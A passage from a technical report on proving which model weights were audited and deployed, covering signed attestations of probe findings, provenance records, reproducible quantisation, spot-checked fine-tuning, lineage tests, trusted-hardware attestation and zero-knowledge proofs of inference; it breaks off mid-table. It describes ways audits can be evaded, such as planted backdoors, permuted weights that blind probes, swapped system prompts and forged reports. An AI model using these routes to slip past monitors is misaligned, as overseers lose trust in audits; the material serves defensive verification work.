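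Such a claim can use the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. SLSA's *Software attestations* calls these statements attestations and warns against confusing them with hardware-based remote attestation. An in-toto statement has four required fields, according to mlieberman85's *OpenAPI type definition of SLSA* (2023). The field "_type" gives the version of the format, "subject" identifies the files by digest, "predicateType" gives the type of claim, and "predicate" contains the claim.

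Suppose an auditor tests a probe for harmful requests on the customer-support assistant. The statement might read as follows, with invented values and with short labels in place of the web-style identifiers that real statements use for the two type fields:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "support-assistant-7b",
    "digest": {"sha256": "a7c4f3d2..."}
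  }],
  "predicateType": "internal finding, version 0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "claim": "The probe detects harmful requests",
    "method": "linear probe, average over the user's message",
    "layer": 18,
    "probe": {"sha256": "71be09d4..."},
    "testPrompts": {
      "sha256": "0c5f8a36...",
      "harmful": 2000,
      "benign": 10000
    },
    "conditions": {
      "numberFormat": "16-bit",
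      "adapter": "applied",
      "systemPrompt": {"sha256": "d94b60e1..."}
    },
    "threshold": 2.326,
    "result": {"harmfulFlagged": 1140, "benignFlagged": 100},
    "date": "2026-12-01",
    "recheckIf": [
      "the subject's digest changes",
      "any of the conditions change",
      "benign prompts flagged fall below 0.5% or exceed 2%"
    ]
  }
}
```

The result gives counts, so readers can calculate the detection rate (57%) and the false-positive rate (1%) and judge how precise they are. The probe and the test prompts have their own digests because the finding depends on them too. An auditor can keep the prompts private, so that nobody trains a model on them, and still prove later which prompts the test used. For a finding of absence, the auditor would replace the threshold with a description of the search, including the tools, layers and prompts it covered and how often the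 same search finds behaviours that researchers have planted.

The auditor then signs the statement. A customer can check the signature and the auditor's identity, build a manifest from their own copy of the files, and compare its root with the statement's subject. They can also confirm they have the same probe and system prompt. These checks don't show that the auditor counted correctly, so the customer would have to run the test again or trust the auditor. CoSAI recommends deciding whether to trust a signer before validating the signature, and trusting the signer less after it makes a false claim.

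Using in-toto this way for findings about a model's internals is a proposal, although people working on OMS have described similar statements about ordinary tests. In ralphbean's design, every signed statement about a model has the model's root hash as its subject. A company's quality team tests a model and adds a signed result, and the company's server checks for the required signatures before running the model. Maruseac wants version 2 of OMS to put all such statements in one file, including evaluation scores and records that one model is a quantised copy of another.

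Auditors often finish their work after a model's release, so their findings should not be part of the developer's original signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains that if the signature covered a shared file of statements, adding a statement would invalidate the signature. Keeping the statements independent avoids this but makes them easier to remove. Maruseac notes that if a shared file held one statement per line, somebody could delete a line. A customer can refuse any model that lacks a statement from a particular auditor, but this won't catch the removal of an unfavourable finding the customer has never heard of. An auditor can protect such a finding by recording it in a public log.

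### When the digest and the model's behaviour disagree

Repackaging a model changes its digest even if every weight stays the same. If a hosting company splits the two weight files into four, the manifest has new file names and digests. The OMS software hashes files or pieces of files. According to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, it does not yet hash tensors, the separate blocks of numbers inside the files. Tensor digests would stay the same if the tensors were regrouped into different files. To show without tensor digests that the weights are unchanged, the host can reassemble the original files, or someone can sign a record that links the old root to the new one.

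Even a tensor digest can change while the model's answers stay the same. Suppose someone swaps the first two numbers in every activation and rearranges all the weights to match. The model computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences, but a probe built for the old order no longer works. The invented probe near the start had coefficients (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset of −1, and gave the poisoning request a score of 2. After the swap, the same request has the activation (0.5, 1.5, 1) and scores 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −1, so the probe misses it. An auditor who sees a new digest can't keep an old finding about internals just because the answers are the same.

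A mismatch is more dangerous when every file's digest matches but the model behaves differently. Operators usually send the system prompt with each request instead of storing it with the model. Suppose the company replaces "You help customers with their orders" with "You are a pharmacist. Answer every question about doses in full." All five files are unchanged, so the signature is still valid. But the model processes the new instructions before each customer's message, which can change its answers and the activations the probe reads. Harmless questions about medicines may now score above the threshold. The signed finding reveals the problem only because the auditor recorded the system prompt's digest among the conditions.

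A server can also change the model without changing the files, by rounding the weights to 4 bits as it loads them or by skipping the adapter. The manifest lists the company's files but not how the company uses them, so the statement also has to record the number format and the adapter.

### How a closed lab can commit to its weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can still publish their root hash. Nobody can work backwards from the root to the weights, and there are far too many possible weights to guess. Once the root is public, the company can't pass off different files to an auditor as the originals. Cryptographers call a hash published this way a commitment. A dated entry in a public log would also prove that the company had committed to those files by that date.

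Publishing the whole manifest would reveal the file names and let outsiders confirm guesses about short files. For example, someone who suspects that the chat template is a copy of a public one could hash the public version and compare the digests. The company can avoid this by publishing only the root, which outsiders can't use to check such guesses because it also depends on the secret weights. If a short text such as a system prompt needs its own digest, the company can put a long random number in front of the text before hashing and give that number only to the auditor.

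To check the commitment, the auditor needs the published root, the rules for building the manifest, and access to the files. The files can stay on the company's machines as long as the auditor can run their own hashing program there. An employee reading out a matching digest proves nothing, because the employee could have copied the published root. The auditor should also load the model they examine from the files they just hashed. Otherwise the company could have them hash one set of files and examine another.

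An auditor can check the chat template without access to the weights. The company gives the auditor the template and the full manifest. The auditor hashes the manifest to confirm that it matches the published root, then hashes the template and compares the result with the template's line in the manifest. The auditor then knows which template the company committed to, but has seen only the file names and digests of the weights.

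Companies can also run Sigstore privately, which the OMS software has supported since version 1.1. A company could then sign every checkpoint during training without announcing each one. Outsiders can't see a private log, and its owner might be able to rewrite it, so the company should still publish the root of each checkpoint its reports mention. If Anthropic and METR had each printed a root beside their results for Mythos 5.2, readers could tell whether the 43% score for evaluation awareness came from the snapshot METR tested.

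## Recording and proving how one version was made from another

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes its digest, and so does training a backdoor into it. An auditor who has only the old and new digests can't tell which of these happened. The auditor also needs provenance, a record of the new version's source and the steps that produced it.

### What a provenance record contains

The best-known format for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which OpenSSF maintains. An SLSA record is an in-toto statement, like the auditor's signed finding, but its predicate describes a production step. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the record's contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and the digests of all dependencies.

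Engineers designed SLSA for compiling programs, but quantisation also turns input files into output files. Suppose the company with the customer-support assistant compresses its chat model to 4 bits. A shortened record, with invented values, might read:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "chat-7b-4bit",
    "digest": {"sha256": "0d97b1c8..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
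  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "quantise a model",
      "externalParameters": {"format": "4-bit"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "chat-7b", "digest": {"sha256": "e83b52d1..."}},
        {"name": "calibration file", "digest": {"sha256": "6f10ac93..."}},
        {"name": "quantiser", "digest": {"sha256": "b4427e0d..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
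      "builder": {"id": "company build service"},
      "metadata": {"finishedOn": "2026-11-30"}
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the output, and the resolved dependencies are the inputs. The build type and parameters describe the step, and the builder is the service that carried it out.

The value of a record depends on who could have faked it, and SLSA's build levels set increasing protections against forgery. At level 1 a record exists but may be unsigned. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps, so an employee who controls the quantisation script can't forge the record. Some papers, such as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), still use an older four-level scheme, whose top level requires sealed-off builds and review by two people.

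A deployed model usually results from several steps, each with its own record:

| Step | Inputs | Settings to record | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | base model 51c0e7aa…, training data, code | methods and their order, learning rates, random seeds | chat model e83b52d1… |
| Quantisation | chat model e83b52d1…, calibration file, quantiser | number format of each tensor, compiler settings | 4-bit model 0d97b1c8… |
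| Adapter training | 4-bit model 0d97b1c8…, customer's data, code | adapter size, learning rate, number of steps | adapter f26a04be… |

Each model's digest appears again as an input in the next row. If someone had secretly fine-tuned the chat model before quantising it, an honest build service would have recorded an input digest that didn't match the chat model's, breaking the chain at that step. CoSAI wants a new signature for every fine-tuned or quantised copy, and ranks linked signatures as the second of three maturity levels, above signing models individually.

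A complete chain can still include a harmful step. If the customer's data contain a backdoor, the last record will list the data's digest as it would for clean data. But the auditor will know exactly which data and code to inspect.

### What a bill of materials leaves out

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes how both now cover models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. If auditors find a backdoor in a base model, a company can search its lists for every product that contains that model.

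Such a list describes what is in a product more than how it was made. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that an AI bill of materials can name a model but does not record the process that produced a change. An inventory of the assistant could list the chat model, the 4-bit format and the customer's data without showing whether the company trained the adapter before or after quantisation. The entries may also be only the supplier's claims. The tool kBs-aibom addresses this by labelling each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved.

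### Rebuilding a version and comparing the bits

Anyone who can repeat a step doesn't have to trust the record of it. In software, engineers compile the published source code again and check that the result matches the released program bit for bit. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) report that this works for over 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and test whether it also works for quantised models.

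One study examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer GGUF files, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. None recorded enough for an exact rebuild, because none gave the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Only 19 named the release of the quantising software. Yet the full-precision weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

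Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories. They matched one using only what the publisher disclosed on the model pages. Seven matched on a standard PC processor once they supplied two missing settings (the number format of each tensor and a compiler option that affects how multiplications and additions round). The eighth file came from older software, and none of the six set-ups they tried reproduced it.

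The quantiser uses a calibration file to determine which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this file from the same text, its values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.006%, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the file itself and put its digest in the record.

Exact matching is worth this effort because small malicious edits can look like rounding differences. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the weights for a single token. They could not distinguish the edits from harmless variation using statistical tests, but an exact rebuild would have revealed the changes.

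Training is much harder to repeat than quantisation. A full rebuild takes as much computing as the original run, and the auditor would need data, code and weights that companies usually keep secret. The results may differ even if everyone is honest, because computers round after each operation. When rounding to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chips that add many numbers in parallel can add them in a different order from one run or machine to the next, and each training step carries forward the rounding errors of the previous one.

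### Spot checks on a training run

Researchers have tried to verify training without repeating all of it. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps checkpoints and a log of the data so that a verifier can repeat selected stretches of training. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that models already released usually lack these records. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or weights, but they are still far too slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that can add as much as 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion weights takes to produce a single token. Another system covers training, but only of LoRA adapters.

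Proving which data went into a model is also unsolved in general. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explore how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that developers still had no efficient way to bind signed statements about training data to the models they train on it.

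AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues released in March 2026, makes checking practical in a narrower case. A customer sends data to a provider, which fine-tunes a secret model on it, and the customer never sees the weights. The procedure has three stages:

1. The provider publishes the base model's digest before agreeing any contract. The customer computes the digests of the training data.
2. AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. The provider stores the activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) at the block's edges, along with the weights and optimiser state at its start and end. It sends the digests of all these to the customer.
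3. After training, the customer chooses some blocks. A trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator, loads each chosen block and checks the stored numbers against their digests. It then repeats the block's computation and reports to the customer whether the results agree.

The comparison tolerates small rounding differences, so the TEE doesn't need the same hardware as the original run. The provider has to send the digests before it knows which blocks the customer will choose. Since each block's outputs are inputs to its neighbours, the checks link back to the published base model and the customer's own data.

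If the provider cheated in k of N blocks and the customer checks n at random, the chance of missing all of them is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them bad, a customer who checks only ten has about a 65% chance of catching the provider. Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, with blocks of four layers by eight steps:

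| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10%, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Swaps every layer for another model's, at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
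| Tampers with 10% of the weights, at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Reaching the 97.8% requires more checking than the 10% suggests. With the usual batch size of 16, this run has only 16 blocks where data enter, and checking one or two of them couldn't produce that rate. The 10% must be a share of all blocks, so the customer would be checking most of those 16.

The last row is the most worrying for safety, because someone planting a backdoor may need to change only a few weights once. To be sure of catching this, a customer has to check every block. When the team planted two known kinds of backdoor, the affected blocks clearly failed the check. They also found that successful tampering changes weights by orders of magnitude more than rounding does. But they tested changes made all at once, and an attacker might be able to spread a change over many steps, keeping each part within the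 tolerance.

Recording made full fine-tuning 18% to 36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11% to 28% slower for Qwen3-14B, depending on the size of the blocks. With LoRA, the slowdown was 13% to 17%. Checking one block of a full fine-tune took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. Storage is a bigger obstacle. Recording a full fine-tune of Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples took at least 179 gigabytes. At that rate, recording one on 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models, would take about 70 terabytes.

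AFTUNE can establish that a provider followed the agreed procedure, but its checks would not detect a backdoor already in the base model or the customer's own data.

### Testing for shared ancestry

Often nobody has kept a record that an auditor can trust. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a count in which over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Researchers have developed statistical tests for signs of descent in the models themselves.

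One such sign is the order of the units inside a layer. Rearranging the units, along with their connections, wouldn't change a model's answers, so two models trained from separate random starting weights are unlikely to share an order. A fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other. Unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on if the models share an ancestor, whereas the matches are in random order if the models are unrelated. The test yields a p-value, the chance that unrelated models would line up at least this well. It was below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for related models, even for one trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor.

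Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version of the test that withstands shuffling, but it doesn't give an exact p-value.

An outsider who can only send prompts can compare the models' answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a model and its suspected parent random short prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They also compare the model with unrelated control models, and conclude that it descends from the suspected parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the model agrees with any control. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compare models by the directions in their activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

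| Test | What it needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | weights | 210 pairs from 21 models | found all 69 related pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | answers | over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% of reported descents were real; found 80–90% of real ones |
| Xu and Sheng | activations | 76 descendants of 6 model families | named the right family every time |
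| Bin Adil and Aamir | samples of the weights | 15 models, each against 8 candidate parents | found all 13 parents; no false alarms in the other 107 pairs |
| Thakur and Khoury | weights | 97 pairs of small models | separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly |

Some of these perfect scores come from small samples. A test that misses one parent in five would still find all 13 parents out of 13 about once in 18 tries. The test by Nikolić and colleagues has the most realistic error rates, but they assumed that nobody was trying to evade it.

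An auditor can learn little about what happened between two versions, even from a correct result. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. If a developer trains a model from new random weights on another model's answers, the weight tests also classify the two as unrelated, although the new model may have learned the other's faults. Most importantly for safety, knowing a model's ancestry doesn't reveal whether fine-tuning added a backdoor.

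### Carrying a finding from one version to the next

An auditor can combine provenance with the measured effects of model updates in one argument:

1. The finding holds for version A.
2. Version B is what step T produces from A.
3. Steps like T rarely overturn findings of this kind, at a measured rate.
4. Therefore the finding probably holds for B.

Let e_A be the chance that the finding about A is wrong, e_R the chance that the record is wrong, and e_T the chance that the step overturns the finding. The conclusion then holds with probability of at least

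1 − e_A − e_R − e_T

even if the three errors are related.

Suppose a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones well, and the company wants to know whether the probe's AUROC on the 4-bit chat model stays within 0.05 of the original. Let e_A be 2% and e_R be 1%. Duan found large drops in 1.5% of tests after standard quantisation. Subtracting all three percentages from 100% gives the company at least 95.5% confidence. An adapter trained on a 4-bit model caused large drops in 53.8% of tests, so for the assistant with its adapter, the guaranteed confidence is only about 43%, and the company should measure the probe again.

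The premise about A has to match exactly what the auditor established. Duan measured AUROC, so the 95.5% applies only to how the probe ranks prompts. It doesn't apply to the signed finding that the probe flags 57% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones, because those rates also depend on the threshold.

Evidence for the record varies greatly in strength. An exact rebuild makes it almost certain that B is what T produces from A. With an SLSA record at level 3, the auditor has to trust the build service. With AFTUNE, confidence depends on how many blocks the customer checked. A lineage test supports only the claim that the two models are related, and doesn't rule out other changes to B.

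The premise about the step's effect is usually the weakest. A rate measured on some models applies to another only if the model, the step and the finding are similar, and Duan's figures come from two small models. The effect also depends on the kind of step. Xu and Sheng compared the refusal direction in seven base models with that in their descendants. The cosine similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after quantisation, 0.80 to 0.96 with adapters, 0.68 to 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.67 to 0.79 after merging with other models. The lower similarities after fine-tuning and merging are a good reason to retest a finding about refusal after either step. But they don't give a value for e_T, because they don't measure how often removing the old direction would still stop refusals.

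Rates from ordinary models also don't apply to a model that an attacker has set up to misbehave after quantisation. Liu and Tsai note that an exact rebuild would reproduce such an attack.

Each step between the version examined and the version deployed adds a record that could be wrong and a change to the model that could overturn the finding. Examiners should therefore work on the latest version they can.

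None of these studies measured how often an ordinary fine-tune introduces a hidden goal, so the argument has no value for e_T when the finding is that a model has no hidden goal. The provenance record can still help the auditor look for one, because it identifies the data and code that could have introduced it.

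## Proving that the audited weights are the ones running

Signatures and provenance records describe files, but a customer who sends a prompt gets back only text and can't tell which files produced it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. Trusted hardware can provide such a guarantee by reporting which program and weights it loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof can do so by showing that an answer was computed with weights the company has committed to.

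### How a machine shows what it is running

A TEE keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory, which the machine's operator can't read and can't change without detection. Current TEEs such as Intel's TDX can hold a whole virtual machine, meaning an operating system with all its software. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is inside. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how this works with TDX:

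1. When the virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX software hashes its contents. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, such as a random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report.
3. The program in the virtual machine loads the weights, hashes them, and puts the digest and the challenge into the report.
4. The processor adds the measurement and a checksum that depends on a key inside the chip.
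5. A separate protected program verifies the checksum and signs the report with a key that Intel vouches for.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the challenge and the measurement, then compares the weights' digest with the one in the auditor's statement.

A GPU does most of a language model's arithmetic, so it needs its own report covering its firmware and settings. An encrypted session ties the GPU to the virtual machine.

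The start-up measurement covers the program but not weights that are loaded later. The verifier relies on the program to compute the weights' digest correctly, so someone has to read the program's source code, build it, and confirm that the build gives the same measurement. If the customer-support assistant from the earlier example ran in a TEE, a report with the correct root, a7c4f3d2…, but an unknown measurement wouldn't prove that it is running the audited weights, because the unknown program could have copied the root from the auditor's statement.

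### An attested audit, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of such reports that links a safety test to the answer a user receives. The design is for cases where the company won't share its weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. At each step, a new TEE starts and publishes a report on its own program, along with a new public key. The company and the auditor check the report before encrypting anything with that key, so only the measured program can read what they send.

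In an optional first step, the company sends the full model to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which quantises it, hashes both versions and signs a report linking the two hashes. Outsiders can then confirm that one model is a quantised copy of the other without seeing either.

For the audit, the company sends the quantised model to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor sends it the test program and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can tamper with the measurements. It releases one overall result and publishes the report in a public log.

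Another TEE serves the model to users. It first downloads the earlier reports and includes them in its own. It then receives the model, hashes it, and shuts down if the hash is wrong. It sends a new report with each answer.

| Step | What the signed report links |
|---|---|
| Preparation | digest of the full model → digest of the quantised model |
| Audit | digests of the quantised model and of the test program and data → result |
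| Service | digest of the served model, the prompt and the audit result → answer |

A report for each answer can also reveal changes that a signature on a file can't reveal. If the service switched a conversation to a fallback model, the next answer would come with a different digest or no report.

The design lets a company audit the quantised model and serve the full one, on the grounds that the audit is a valid approximation. But the reports prove only that one model came from the other, not that safety findings about the quantised model hold for the full one. The attacks in *ReQOR* show that a model can behave differently before and after quantisation. The published pseudocode also contains a mistake. It passes the digests of the model and the test to the signing step but leaves out the result, so if it were implemented literally, an attacker could publish a false score beside a valid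 report.

### What the prototype cost, and why

The team built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs on CPUs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 CPU cores without an enclave, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 |
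| GPU without a TEE, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

The GPU was 110 times as fast as the enclave, almost entirely because the enclave ran on CPUs. Even without an enclave, the GPU was 99 times as fast as the CPUs, and the enclave slowed them by a further factor of 1.1. The enclave was also 48 times as expensive as the GPU. CPUs alone cost 22 times as much as the GPU, and the enclave multiplied that by 2.2. The enclave affected cost more than speed because the team had to rent a bigger machine to set four cores aside. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 as the prototype's cost relative to a GPU, but in their table that is the ratio for CPUs without an enclave.

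On a 500-question general-knowledge test, the model scored 51.4% in the enclave, 52.6% on the same number of cores outside it, and 58.9% on the GPU. Chance alone can easily move a score by two points on a test of this size, so the enclave made no visible difference. The team attributes the GPU version's higher score mainly to differences in the number format and the length of text the model could take in.

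### Confidential GPUs

GPUs with their own TEE remove most of this overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one machine with NVIDIA's confidential mode on and off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU, well-configured software | under 1% |
| 4 GPUs, model with 229 billion weights | about 1.5% |
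| 8 GPUs, same model | about 3% |
| 8 GPUs, training | 10–13% |
| 1 GPU, standard software without changes | 34–39% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic, but it encrypts every command to a GPU and all traffic between GPUs, which takes time. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer, and standard software can send nearly 200 commands for each step of text generation. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, removes most of that delay. Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows short answers proportionally more than long ones. With eight GPUs, the slowdown was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but no more than about 5% for answers of 2,048.

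Some earlier assessments were more pessimistic than these measurements. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not work together, and they expected an overhead of about five times when using just one. In March 2026 Jin and colleagues, who developed AFTUNE, still called it impractical to run whole pipelines for large models inside TEEs. Asad and Grunseid have since served a model with 397 billion weights on eight confidential GPUs, losing between 2% and 11% of its speed depending on prompt length. However, they did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

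### Reports for fine-tuning, quantisation and conversations

Chantasantitam and colleagues extended attestation to more stages of a model's life. On an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, their system signs reports for data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation, single answers and whole conversations. An auditor can link these reports by their digests, for instance connecting a fine-tuning report to reports for the answers the model later gives.

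Training data are often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, which the operator controls, and usually in random order. It therefore hashes each record dᵢ together with its position i at the moment of reading, and multiplies the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here q is a large prime. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so reading the data in shuffled order still gives the expected H. If the operator alters a record or swaps two records, H changes.

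These reports added at most 2.3% to the time for fine-tuning and 4.8% for quantisation, compared with the same work in a TEE without them. A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the program spent 27 seconds hashing the model and its other inputs and outputs. A conversation of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227. The added time per answer would keep falling if a service hashed the weights once and kept them in protected memory.

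### Auditing activations instead of answers

Both systems test what a model writes. Suppose the auditor wants a TEE to confirm the signed finding that a probe on the customer-support assistant flags 57% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones. The test program then has to read the assistant's activations at layer 18. It can do this without revealing the weights to the auditor because it runs in the same TEE as the model. The finding consists of a few counts, so it can leave the TEE under the rule that only an overall result may leave.

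Searching for a hidden goal fits this arrangement less well. Investigators look at some activations and then decide where to look next, and everything they see reveals a little about the model. An automated investigator, such as the one Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, could work inside the TEE and release only its conclusions, but outsiders would have to accept them without seeing the evidence.

Reading activations can also slow the model down. Researchers usually read them with short pieces of code that run between layers, but a GPU skips such code when it replays a recorded graph. In a test of a 9-billion-weight model in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid measured 1,179 tokens per second with recorded graphs and 127 without. An auditor can accept the slower speed for a few thousand test prompts, but a company that runs a probe on all its traffic would need to build the probe into the graph.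 The GPU can then compute the score itself and send out one number per prompt instead of the whole activation. This also keeps most of the data off the encrypted link between GPU and CPU, which is many times slower than an unencrypted one.

A report on a model's internals must include more digests than a report on its answers. If it included only the digests of the weights and test data, a company could pass the audit with one probe and run another. The TEE should therefore also hash the probe and confirm the other conditions in the signed finding, such as the layer and the system prompt. If the finding is about an SAE feature, the report must include both the SAE's digest and the feature's number, because the number identifies a feature only within a particular SAE.

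Matching digests don't guarantee matching activations, because the audit program and the serving software may round differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that even the GPU code and batch shape can change the results. The safest solution is to run the audit on the serving software, so that both reports have the same measurement. Otherwise, the auditor can store the probe's scores on some reference prompts, and the serving TEE can rerun those prompts and report the differences.

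The acceptable difference depends on the finding. In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts. If the serving software raises every score by 0.02, the false-positive rate becomes 1.05%, which hardly matters. Raising every score by 0.27 brings the rate to 2%, and lowering every score by 0.25 brings it to 0.5%, the limits at which the signed finding requires a recheck.

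Nobody seems to have built an attested audit of activations. The reports in *Attestable Audits* cover quantisation, test results and answers, and those in PAL\*M also cover data preparation and training, but neither covers activations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that such an audit could use. The server hashes all the activations behind an answer into one root, then reveals a random path through them, along with the weights on that path. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12 milliseconds. A server could therefore commit to its activations on every request with little delay, but checking one random path would probably miss an error in a few activations elsewhere.

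### Which services offer attested inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as of May, and covered Amazon's Bedrock in less detail. None of them offered API customers attested inference or monitoring of activations. Google and Amazon rented out trusted execution environments, but their own model services didn't expose them, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document confidential inference.

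Ansari attributes the lack of attested inference to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that providers could add it within two to three years. Ansari estimates that certificates linking each answer to exact weights will take five to ten years. That seems pessimistic, because the *Attestable Audits* design already includes a report of this kind for every answer.

Smaller hosts may be ahead of the large ones. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal list on GitHub, reports that the host Tinfoil links the TEE's measurement to a cryptographic commitment to the weights. Customers can also rent confidential GPUs and run an open model on them with their own measured software. For a closed model such as Claude, they depend on the developer to offer this kind of verification.

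### Trust in the hardware makers

Everyone who accepts an attestation report trusts the company that made the chip. An attacker who extracts a signing key can sign a convincing report for any program and any weights. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues cite side channels (inferring secrets from effects such as timing), malicious interrupts, and memory aliasing (two addresses leading to the same memory). *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) adds attacks that exploit how processors run instructions ahead of time.

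Chip makers can fix many flaws with new firmware, and because attestation reports cover the firmware, a verifier can refuse reports from machines with outdated firmware. But a fix doesn't restore confidence in reports that vulnerable machines signed earlier, so an old audit may need to be repeated. Attestation also relies on digital signatures, so if the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December affect the makers' signature schemes, someone could forge reports even if the chips have no flaws.

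Physical attacks are a particular concern here because the developer is the party that might swap out the audited weights, and it may own the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their security claims. That may suit a customer who mainly fears a remote intruder or a dishonest employee without access to the machines, but it leaves out attacks by a developer that has such access. Running the model in another company's data centre makes a physical attack by the developer much harder.

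Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several makers. A verifier who demands matching reports from all of them would be fooled only if every TEE had failed. But a flaw in any one TEE could leak the model or the test questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights W. With each answer y, it then proves that

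y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, r is the random seed used to choose tokens, and F is the model's computation. The customer can check the proof without having the weights, and the proof reveals nothing else about them.

Checking takes less work than repeating the computation because random tests expose errors. Suppose that multiplying some weights by an activation should give (5, 8), but the server reports (5, 7). The verifier picks random numbers r₁ and r₂ and compares 5r₁ + 7r₂ with the correct sum, 5r₁ + 8r₂. The two agree only if r₂ is zero. In Solberg's system, Sable, the random numbers come from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so r₂ is practically never zero. Further steps let the server prove the correct sum from its committed weights, so the verifier doesn't need the weights. Over the whole proof, a false claim has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing.

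The largest model with such a proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve, a system from a team led by Anthropic, handles this model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system on 2 November.

| System | Largest model | Time to prove | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
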